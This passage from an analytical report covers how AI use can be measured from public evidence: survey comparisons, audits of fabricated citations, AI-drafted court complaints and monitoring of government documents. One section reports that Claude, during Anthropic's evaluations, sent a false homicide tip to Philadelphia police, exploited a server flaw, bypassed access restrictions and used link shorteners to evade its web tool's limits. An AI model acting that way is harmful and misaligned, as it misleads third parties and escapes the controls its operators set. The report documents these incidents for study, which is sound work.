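Public documents also come from an unrepresentative set of people. Scientists, programmers and journalists publish often, while nurses, electricians and call-centre staff rarely do. Much of the research covers only English, and the 2.5 million papers that Bekkerman and colleagues studied include none from the humanities or social sciences. If a sample contains too few Vietnamese web pages, researchers can give those pages more weight. They can't do that for a job that produces no public documents, so surveys and provider logs are the only realistic way to cover it.

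### When agreement with surveys means something

Surveys of researchers offer a comparison that doesn't depend on writing style. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing. They think this agrees well with their own 2025 estimates of 53% of biomedical abstracts and 77% of full papers.

The figures needn't match even if both are right, because the survey counts people and the estimates count papers. If each paper has two authors, and each author independently has a 70% chance of using AI, 91% of the papers will have AI help. But a researcher who uses AI for some papers may not use it for all of them. Wiley's respondents may also differ from biomedical authors.

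Two flawed measures can also agree by coincidence. Suppose the true share is $\theta$, and two methods give $\theta + b_1$ and $\theta + b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their errors. If the results agree, the errors are about equal, but both could be 20 percentage points. Similar errors are likely when the methods are related. Visokay and colleagues, for example, did not treat Pangram's commercial detector as independent confirmation of the open version, because the two make similar errors.

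Agreement between two measures is most informative when one can only be too low and the other only too high, because the truth must then lie between them. If they nearly agree, both are nearly right. Surveys and word counts don't meet this condition. People may conceal AI use from a survey, which lowers its result, but people interested in AI may be more likely to respond, which raises it. Word counts can also be wrong in either direction. Holzwarth and colleagues say actual use may exceed the survey figures because of underreporting, but that argument would make almost any lower survey result compatible with their estimates.

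The change over time is more convincing. Gray cites 2023 surveys in which 25% to 30% of researchers reported using language models to help write papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 19% for full papers that year. Both measures have since risen by more than 40 percentage points, and a constant error in either one couldn't produce such a rise. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is better evidence of a large increase in AI use than of any exact figure.

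Papers' own declarations are a much poorer guide to actual use. Gray reports that researchers searching databases that index millions of papers found fewer than 500 from 2023 that acknowledged using generative AI.

A stronger test would be to ask authors how they wrote particular papers and then run the detection method on those papers. ICML had both survey answers and detector results, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could match a reviewer's answers to their reviews. Matched data would show which kinds of use each method misses, and whether people who conceal their use also write in ways that detectors miss.

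The table lists the main sources of error and the most useful check for each.

| Threat | Direction of bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People pick up AI's words | Too high | Count the words in unscripted speech or supervised writing |
| People avoid well-known AI words | Too low | Pool many common words, including ones AI uses less |
| Human writing changes after 2022 | Either | Compare several baselines and test neutral words |
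| Detectors misjudge some writers | Too high for those writers | Measure false alarms on each group's older texts |
| New models, editing and rewording | Usually too low | Retest on current models and realistic edits |
| AI use leaves no text | Too low for total use | Use surveys or provider logs |
| Some jobs and languages dominate public text | Either, for the wider population | Limit the claim to the corpus or survey the missing groups |

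## Fabricated citations and court filings as signs of harmful use

Most of the AI use that researchers find through wording or labels is harmless. To find harmful use, they need traces that don't depend on anyone admitting to it, especially since companies' annual reports almost never mention harm from AI. The most useful trace so far is the invented citation. Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist, with a believable title, authors and journal. Anyone can look up such a reference, and the result doesn't depend on the author's native language or on how people's vocabulary has changed. Besides revealing AI use, an invented citation shows that nobody checked the reference before publishing it.

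### Two audits of scientific references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work and matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the rest were real references that pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, or whose titles the software had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic sources and extracted the remaining titles again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

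A small and fairly stable share of references had failed these checks even before ChatGPT, for example because of formatting errors or because the databases didn't cover a source. The researchers therefore attribute only the excess over this baseline to AI.

| Archive | Excess as a share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
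| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The steepest growth began in mid-2024. If the trends continued to the end of 2025, these archives gained 146,932 invented references that year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random tenth of the papers and scaled up the result.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, instead judged references one at a time. Their team audited 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026, checking only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one specific paper. Software compared the title in each reference with the title listed under its number. If they differed, a language model screened out cases where someone had merely shortened or garbled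 a real title. The software then searched four databases for the remaining titles. A reference counted as an ordinary error if the software found the work under another number, and as fabricated if it found nothing.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found that 91% of the references the software flagged as fabricated were indeed fabricated. They didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed.

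The audit probably missed a great many fabricated references. In the last quarter of 2025, it found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about twenty times as high, at 27 per 10,000. The main reason is probably that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe the 23% of references they excluded for lacking an identifier as mostly websites, books and similar sources, but many invented papers would also be among them.

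Zhao and colleagues' higher figure is also less certain because it depends on ordinary matching failures having stayed at their old rate after 2022. However, the *Lancet* audit has no data from before ChatGPT, so it can't show how many fabricated references would have appeared without AI. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) as other possible causes.

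Both audits also miss real works cited with false details, or cited for claims that don't appear in them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 faulty references from a machine-learning conference, only 66 of which were completely fabricated.

Invented references may also become harder to recognise. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with that title, so an invented reference can pass if several authors copy it. Google Scholar already contains a growing number of entries that appear only in other papers' reference lists and match no known publication.

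### Why the error rate is not a rate of AI use

Fabricated references are far rarer than AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers had AI help by December 2025, while the *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in fewer than 1% of papers a few weeks later. To estimate one figure from the other, researchers would need to know how often models fabricate references and how often authors catch them.

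Let $r$ be the share of references in a corpus that authors took from a model, $h$ the share of those that the model invented, and $c$ the share of invented references that authors remove before publication. The share of published references that are invented is then

$$f = r\,h\,(1-c)$$

In experiments from 2023 to 2025, $h$ ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the date. The next table shows how much $r$ varies with $h$ and $c$ when $f$ is 0.27%, Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. The values for $c$ are invented.

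| References the model invents ($h$) | Inventions that authors catch ($c$) | References taken from a model ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 90% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 3.0% |

The highest result is 45 times the lowest. Even the correct value of $r$ would not equal the share of papers with AI help, because an author who uses a model only to polish prose takes no references from it.

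Trends in invented references are just as ambiguous. If authors who used to catch 90% of them now catch 80%, the published rate doubles without any change in how often they use AI. The rate also depends on which AI tools authors use. Marker words were already rising in early 2023, more than a year before invented references began rising most steeply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically, account for the delay.

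Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there, so journals and reviewers removed few of them. Nobody knows how many invented references authors removed before posting their preprints, and those removals are the larger part of $c$.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors with 62% fewer earlier papers than the last authors on similar papers. These less-published researchers may use AI more, or they may know the literature less well and so be less likely to notice a fake. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references rises with estimated AI use (a correlation of 0.44). That is good evidence that AI is behind much of the increase, but the correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation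 between subfields unexplained.

Carelessness also seems to be spread across many papers. Most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references were unmatched, while papers with mostly unmatched references increased much less.

### Invented citations in court

In court, opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to look up citations. Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains the main public record of what they find, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. According to Vaquill, a legal-technology company, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

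The database listed 116 cases when Willison (2025) wrote about it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded 1,545 in early June. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026. The pace hardly changed between the first and second parts of 2026.

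A case enters the database only if someone notices the fabrication, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin points out that the number of fake citations in filings, and the number of filings written with AI, must be larger than the database count. That count can also rise because judges become more suspicious, even if lawyers are no more careless than before.

The link to AI is sometimes an inference. In one Canadian case, a tribunal found that a lawyer had cited a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist, and the database lists the AI tool as "Implied". Fake citations can also come from tools other than general-purpose chatbots. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, though those tools may have improved since.

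### More people suing without a lawyer

Court records might also show whether AI is leading people to file lawsuits they would not otherwise have filed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from the financial years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the data, the share had reached 22.3%.

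Cohen-Sasson looked for AI writing in 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from self-represented plaintiffs. The complaints came from the two large categories of case in which self-representation had increased most. Cohen-Sasson ranked each one on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, many marker words and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its average rank exceeded the 75th percentile, a threshold calibrated on complaints from before ChatGPT.

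Some older complaints also passed the threshold, so the useful figure is the increase in the flagged share. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. With stricter and looser thresholds, the increase for freely written complaints ranged from 10.3 to 15.4 points.

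The method assumes that the same kinds of people were suing before and after ChatGPT, which may not be true. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fees fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which suggests that the newer plaintiffs were somewhat better off. If they were also better educated, their vocabulary might be more varied without any help from AI. Cohen-Sasson's best answer is that the three signs appeared in the same complaint 2.6 times as often as chance would predict after ChatGPT, up from 1.3 times before. A general improvement in plaintiffs' writing could produce some of that clustering, but AI drafting is a simpler explanation.

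*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used a detector instead, running Pangram on 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 1.0% of those from 2023. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the share then rose to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, chance alone would typically move the last figure by almost three points.

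The average for 2023 to 2025 is about 5%, well below Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 points for roughly the same period. Different samples probably explain part of the gap, since Cohen-Sasson's figure covers only freely written complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories. Pangram also tends to miss text that a model has only polished. The two studies show change in the same direction, but their estimates differ too much to establish how many plaintiffs use AI.

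### What else could explain the rise

Neither study claims to show that AI caused the increase in self-representation. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults rose over the same period, which could also have driven more people to court without a lawyer.

Shah and Levy's strongest evidence for AI's role is that the share of self-represented litigants rose in simpler kinds of case, where writing the complaint is much of the work, but barely changed in complex fields such as patent law. This comparison doesn't fully answer Tashea, because the simpler cases include consumer credit and foreclosure, where financial trouble would also increase self-representation. But civil rights cases rose sharply too, and debt is a less obvious explanation for those. The share of self-represented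 litigants also stayed near 11% through the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so that recession did not produce a similar rise. A purely local cause is also unlikely, because in all but six states the number of self-represented cases was higher in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Cohen-Sasson's numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the increase in self-represented filings AI drafting could explain. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. The flagged share of all complaints, including those on forms, rose by 9.8 points. If nobody would have filed those extra flagged complaints without AI, and the two categories studied are typical, visible AI drafting would account for a little over a quarter of the additional cases. The rest would have to come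 from AI help that left no trace in the complaint, such as a chatbot telling someone that they have a case, or from causes unrelated to AI.

Some of these plaintiffs may have had good claims and no money for a lawyer, so more lawsuits are not necessarily a harm. The warning sign is that flagged complaints were dismissed more often. Among completed cases with freely written complaints, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with a flagged complaint and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints also contained more legal citations, typically 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4. Cohen-Sasson counted these citations but did not report how many of the cited cases exist. Checking them would be a valuable next step because it would separate careful from careless use of AI, and Charlotin has already built an automated checker for legal references.

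### A false tip to the police

AI agents can now act on websites as well as write documents, and their harmful actions may leave traces that are much harder to recognise. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one such case. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing.

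The police didn't know that AI had sent the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and similar cases. Claude also used a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't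 look for matching traces or check its claim about impact.

The police had the evidence in their own records for almost three months and couldn't identify it, and outside researchers had no access to those records. An invented citation can easily be checked against catalogues of existing works, but there is no such list of genuine tips. People also send false tips, so even proof that a tip was false would not have pointed to AI. The spam filter kept this tip from investigators, but a spam label doesn't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model filled in the form.

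## Tracking government AI use and building a standing monitor

The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them. To spot new or risky uses of AI themselves, governments need to gather evidence regularly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) calls this *ecosystem monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on AI trends so that policymakers can anticipate problems and find ways to intervene.

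Outside estimates of AI use could help an inspector with a small staff choose which agencies to visit first, and help an auditor check whether an agency has declared all its AI systems. They could also help a government find out whether people stopped using a tool it restricted, and help a regulator judge whether too many organisations depend on the same supplier.

### AI text in ten government sources

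Atkinson and O'Bryan designed their July 2026 study as a trial of such monitoring. They collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, dating from 2021 and from January 2024 to 25 April 2026. They used Pangram to score each document by the fraction flagged as AI-generated, then averaged the scores within each source and across each country's sources. The 2026 averages were 0.07 for China (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the United States (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11).

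| Source | Documents from 2026 | Score in 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, China's military newspaper | 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 42 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
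| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |

The other five sources scored at most 0.01 in 2026. Atkinson and O'Bryan count the first four in the table as significant because their intervals exclude zero.

The difference between the two countries is well within sampling error. It also depends on the weight given to each source. DARPA's 13 documents count as much toward the American average as the 86 from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If every document counted equally, the averages would be about 0.08 for China and 0.04 for the United States.

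The high scores probably come from a few documents that AI wrote almost entirely, rather than from a little AI text in many. If AI had written the same share of every document, scores would hardly vary between documents and the intervals would be very narrow. The internet regulator's interval is almost as wide as it would be if AI had written all of 13 of its 100 documents and none of the other 87. By the same reasoning, the results are equivalent to about five fully AI-written documents for the science ministry, four for *Military Review* and one for DARPA.

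Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing appears close to policymaking in China and further from it in the United States. The documents support little more than a suspicion of this, and they don't show that AI drafted a regulation or a military plan. The collection from the internet regulator mixes binding rules with news and commentary, and one high-scoring document that the researchers reprint is an essay praising a new policy. The *PLA Daily* texts are all commentary, and *Military Review* publishes essays that officers and defence researchers write under their own names.

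Low scores can mislead too. The published interval for the White House science office in 2026 is 0.00 to 0.00, but it is based on only five documents. Even if 45% of the office's documents contained AI text, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty.

The near-zero scores for 2021 suggest that Pangram rarely mistakes Chinese official prose for AI text, but it is unclear how much AI-written Chinese the detector misses. Pangram reports good results for Chinese, but Atkinson and O'Bryan found little independent testing. The free version of Pangram caught AI text in other languages only half as often as in English. If the commercial version had the same weakness in Chinese, the true Chinese share would be well above 7%.

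Pangram also helped pay for the study. Nothing suggests that the grant affected the results, and independent tests support the choice of detector. But the company benefits from research that finds new uses for its product, and running another firm's detector on the same 3,068 documents would have been an easy safeguard.

### What American agencies declare

The yearly AI inventories of US federal agencies leave out defence, parts of the intelligence community and national-security uses. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) asks the other agencies to report everything from projects not yet in operation to retired ones, including AI inside other software.

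The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses and gives details that no detector could recover from published text, such as a system's purpose and whether it is still a pilot. Many entries also name the supplier. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 102 uses that rely on Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that rely on Claude. A regulator worried about dependence on one company could start with those entries.

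The inventories also show that official notices are a poor guide to whether an agency's staff use chatbots, because little AI use may reach published documents. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a senior budget official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Yet Pangram flagged only about 1% of the text in the 2026 Federal Register documents that Atkinson and O'Bryan collected.

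But the number of entries is an unreliable measure of growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive reports 105%, because they start from different 2024 totals. FedScoop gives that year's total as 2,133, and Government Executive's 1,757 probably comes from an earlier version of the list. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase measured from the higher total. NASA told FedScoop that it had changed what it reports and that its actual use had not changed much.

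Auditors have repeatedly found gaps in the government's AI inventories. In 2023 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examines the IRS, the US tax agency. In December 2024 the IRS listed 49 uses publicly and 107 internally. The counts differ because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research from the public list. Even the internal list left out several AI tools for building criminal cases, and a project to identify possible insider threats did not appear until June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began.

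Text detection would not have found either omission, because such tools produce no public prose, but it could find undeclared writing tools. If an agency listed no writing tools and a third of its press releases suddenly looked AI-written, an auditor would have good reason to ask why.

In March 2025 the Small Business Administration stopped all its AI use to review its policies. A second GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, found that the pause was still in force in April 2026 except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. The agency had published its first inventory only that March. Researchers could test whether restrictions work by comparing the agency's documents from before and after the pause began. If the share of AI text stayed the same, some staff may have kept using AI through personal accounts.

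Compliance with a ban on one company's models is harder to check. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Employees who switched from Claude to Copilot would produce as much AI text as before, and researchers can't yet reliably identify a model from edited prose. Public code would be more useful, because Claude's co-author line identifies the tool.

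### What Chinese military purchases show

Outside researchers have learned more about AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from its purchasing notices than from its published writing. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Reuters (2025) reviewed a smaller set and found a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

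The notices reveal purposes that a detector could not infer from newspaper text. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Of these tasks, only drafting could leave a stylistic trace. Patents add technical detail. Reuters found a university's patent application for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to respond to small aircraft, and 35 applications from military-linked academics that cited Nvidia's A100 chip.

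Records of awarded contracts also show who supplies the systems. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of military AI contracts, found that close to three quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership.

A request is only evidence of what a military unit wanted. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed or verify every tender that Cheung had seen. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, so a few dozen requests in six months are a tiny share of roughly 4.5 million notices. The notices also leave out classified purchases.

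Still, the notices and the text evidence both suggest that language models became common in at least some parts of the Chinese military in 2025. DeepSeek launched its R1 model that January, and requests for its models spread through the PLA during the year. The AI score of *PLA Daily* rose from 0.01 in 2024 to 0.16 in 2025, though its writers could have used any model, not necessarily one of DeepSeek's.

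| Record | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US agency inventories | Purpose, stage and often supplier | Exempt agencies, withheld uses and omissions |
| Chinese procurement notices | Model and capability that a unit asked for | Classified purchases, and whether anyone uses the product |
| Patents | Technical design, sometimes the chip or model | Whether anyone built the invention |
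| AI text in public documents | Writing with AI, declared or not | Everything that leaves no published text |

### Rules for a regular monitor

Atkinson and O'Bryan propose checking the same sources every month under rules that the researchers register in advance. This would prevent them from choosing sources or thresholds after seeing the results. The registered plan should also state the limits of what the results can support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* calls such a statement an evaluation contract. For this monitor, it might define the headline number as the share of documents from ten named sources that contain AI text, and specify that this doesn't measure a government's total use of AI.

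The monitor should save each document on the day it appears. In the pilot, China's science ministry removed an announcement and both its attachments before the researchers had finished checking their data. They had to collect all the documents from the ministry and *PLA Daily* through the Internet Archive, because the original sites don't keep them reliably. The plan also needs a method for cleaning the text. The *Military Review* articles the researchers reprint still begin with the site's menus, which could make an AI-written article look partly human.

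Each month, the team should test its detectors on old human-written documents from the same sources and on new documents that current models have written or edited in the same style and language. When a company updates its detector, the team can run the old and new versions on the same saved documents, so that it doesn't mistake a better detector for a rise in AI use.

Using two or three detectors from different developers would reduce the risk that one developer's mistakes determine the result. The team should publish each detector's estimate, the number of documents behind it, and a range that accounts for both detector error and sampling error. It should also publish results for months with no change.

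If one organisation's score rises, someone should read the documents, look for a change of format or author, check inventories and purchasing records, and ask the organisation for an explanation before any public claim is made.

### How many documents a month?

Suppose 5% of documents contained AI text last month and the monitor should notice if the share rises to 8%. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two shares. The number of documents it needs in each month is

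$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Setting $z_a$ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the months in which nothing has changed, and setting $z_b$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of this size. The calculation is then

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

This assumes a perfect detector. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the flagged share rises only from 4.95% to 7.32%, and the monitor needs about 1,600 documents a month. If the share was steady over the previous twelve months, comparing each month with those twelve combined reduces the number to about 1,000.

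Documents from the same office also tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent one would. If they come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $r$, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and the monitor needs about 1,400 documents a month. Atkinson and O'Bryan's pilot had fewer than 150 a month in 2026. The same formulas work for their average score, because a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a yes-or-no result with the same average.

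A monthly monitor can detect a modest change across a group of sources that publish often, but rarely in a single source. With 100 documents from one source in each of two years, it would reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the share reached about 17%. DARPA published 13 usable news items in the first four months of 2026, so results for DARPA would be worth reporting once a year at most.

Testing every source separately also produces more false alarms. Ten sources tested monthly for a year would require 120 tests, and at the 5% level about six would signal a change even if nothing had changed. The team could base its public conclusions on the combined figure and treat the individual results as leads to investigate.

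### The case for provider data

Provider logs would be better evidence on many of these questions. Brookings has proposed an index of AI use by industry and region that would convert different kinds of use into a common unit based on tokens. Companies would combine and anonymise the figures before sharing them, under standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Brookings describes this as a partnership with the major providers, but a legal requirement would be stronger, since a company could leave a partnership when the figures became inconvenient.

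Such data would cover the reading, analysis and private drafting that don't appear in public documents. They could also show directly whether federal accounts stopped using Claude after the government's order, or whether a whole industry relied on one provider.

Token counts also have problems. If an office replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses fifty times as many tokens for the same job, the index rises sharply even though the office does no more work with AI. The counts may also miss models that run on customers' own machines. An American law could hardly make DeepSeek disclose how the PLA uses its models.

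To measure AI use in its own economy and agencies, a government would do better to invest in required reporting, because no monitor of public text can measure total use as well. Public traces may be the only evidence available to people studying a foreign government, or to citizens whose own government won't release the data. They can also be used to check official figures. If a provider reported that an agency had stopped using its AI, but the agency's documents looked as AI-written as before, either the figures would be incomplete or staff would have switched to another tool.

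Provider data and estimates from published text would be most useful together. Even a year of provider data for a few agencies would show how closely the AI share of their published text follows their actual use, which nobody knows yet.

### False accusations, concealment and rivalry

A monitor that checks 1,000 human-written documents a month with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about 120 a year. An official whose name is on one of them could be accused of using AI and have no way to disprove it. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting general trends and avoiding confident claims about single documents. Yet the appendix to their paper reprints parts of individual *Military Review* articles with the authors' names and AI scores. A permanent monitor should keep scores for individual documents private unless there is other evidence of AI use.

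Publicity may also make the evidence disappear. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers can't easily check the quotations. Nobody has shown that the PLA removed the requests because of outside research, and government sites often lose old pages. But officials who know that someone is counting AI text can easily rewrite it or publish less, so a sudden fall in the score would be as much a reason to investigate as a rise.

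Evidence about a rival's AI use can quickly become an argument for moving faster or restricting trade. McFaul and Bresnick argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China when they published their examples of PLA requests, in the same week that a committee of the US House of Representatives was due to discuss such limits. They acknowledge that the documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips, but conclude that there is "little doubt" that it is moving quickly on military AI. The requests are good evidence of demand, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the PLA is moving.

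The pilot's numbers would be easy to misuse in the same way. Its samples are far too small and too different to support any ranking, but someone could still divide 7% by 5% and claim that China's government uses AI 40% more than America's. A monitor could make this harder by reporting each country separately, with its interval and sources, and by never publishing a ranking of countries.
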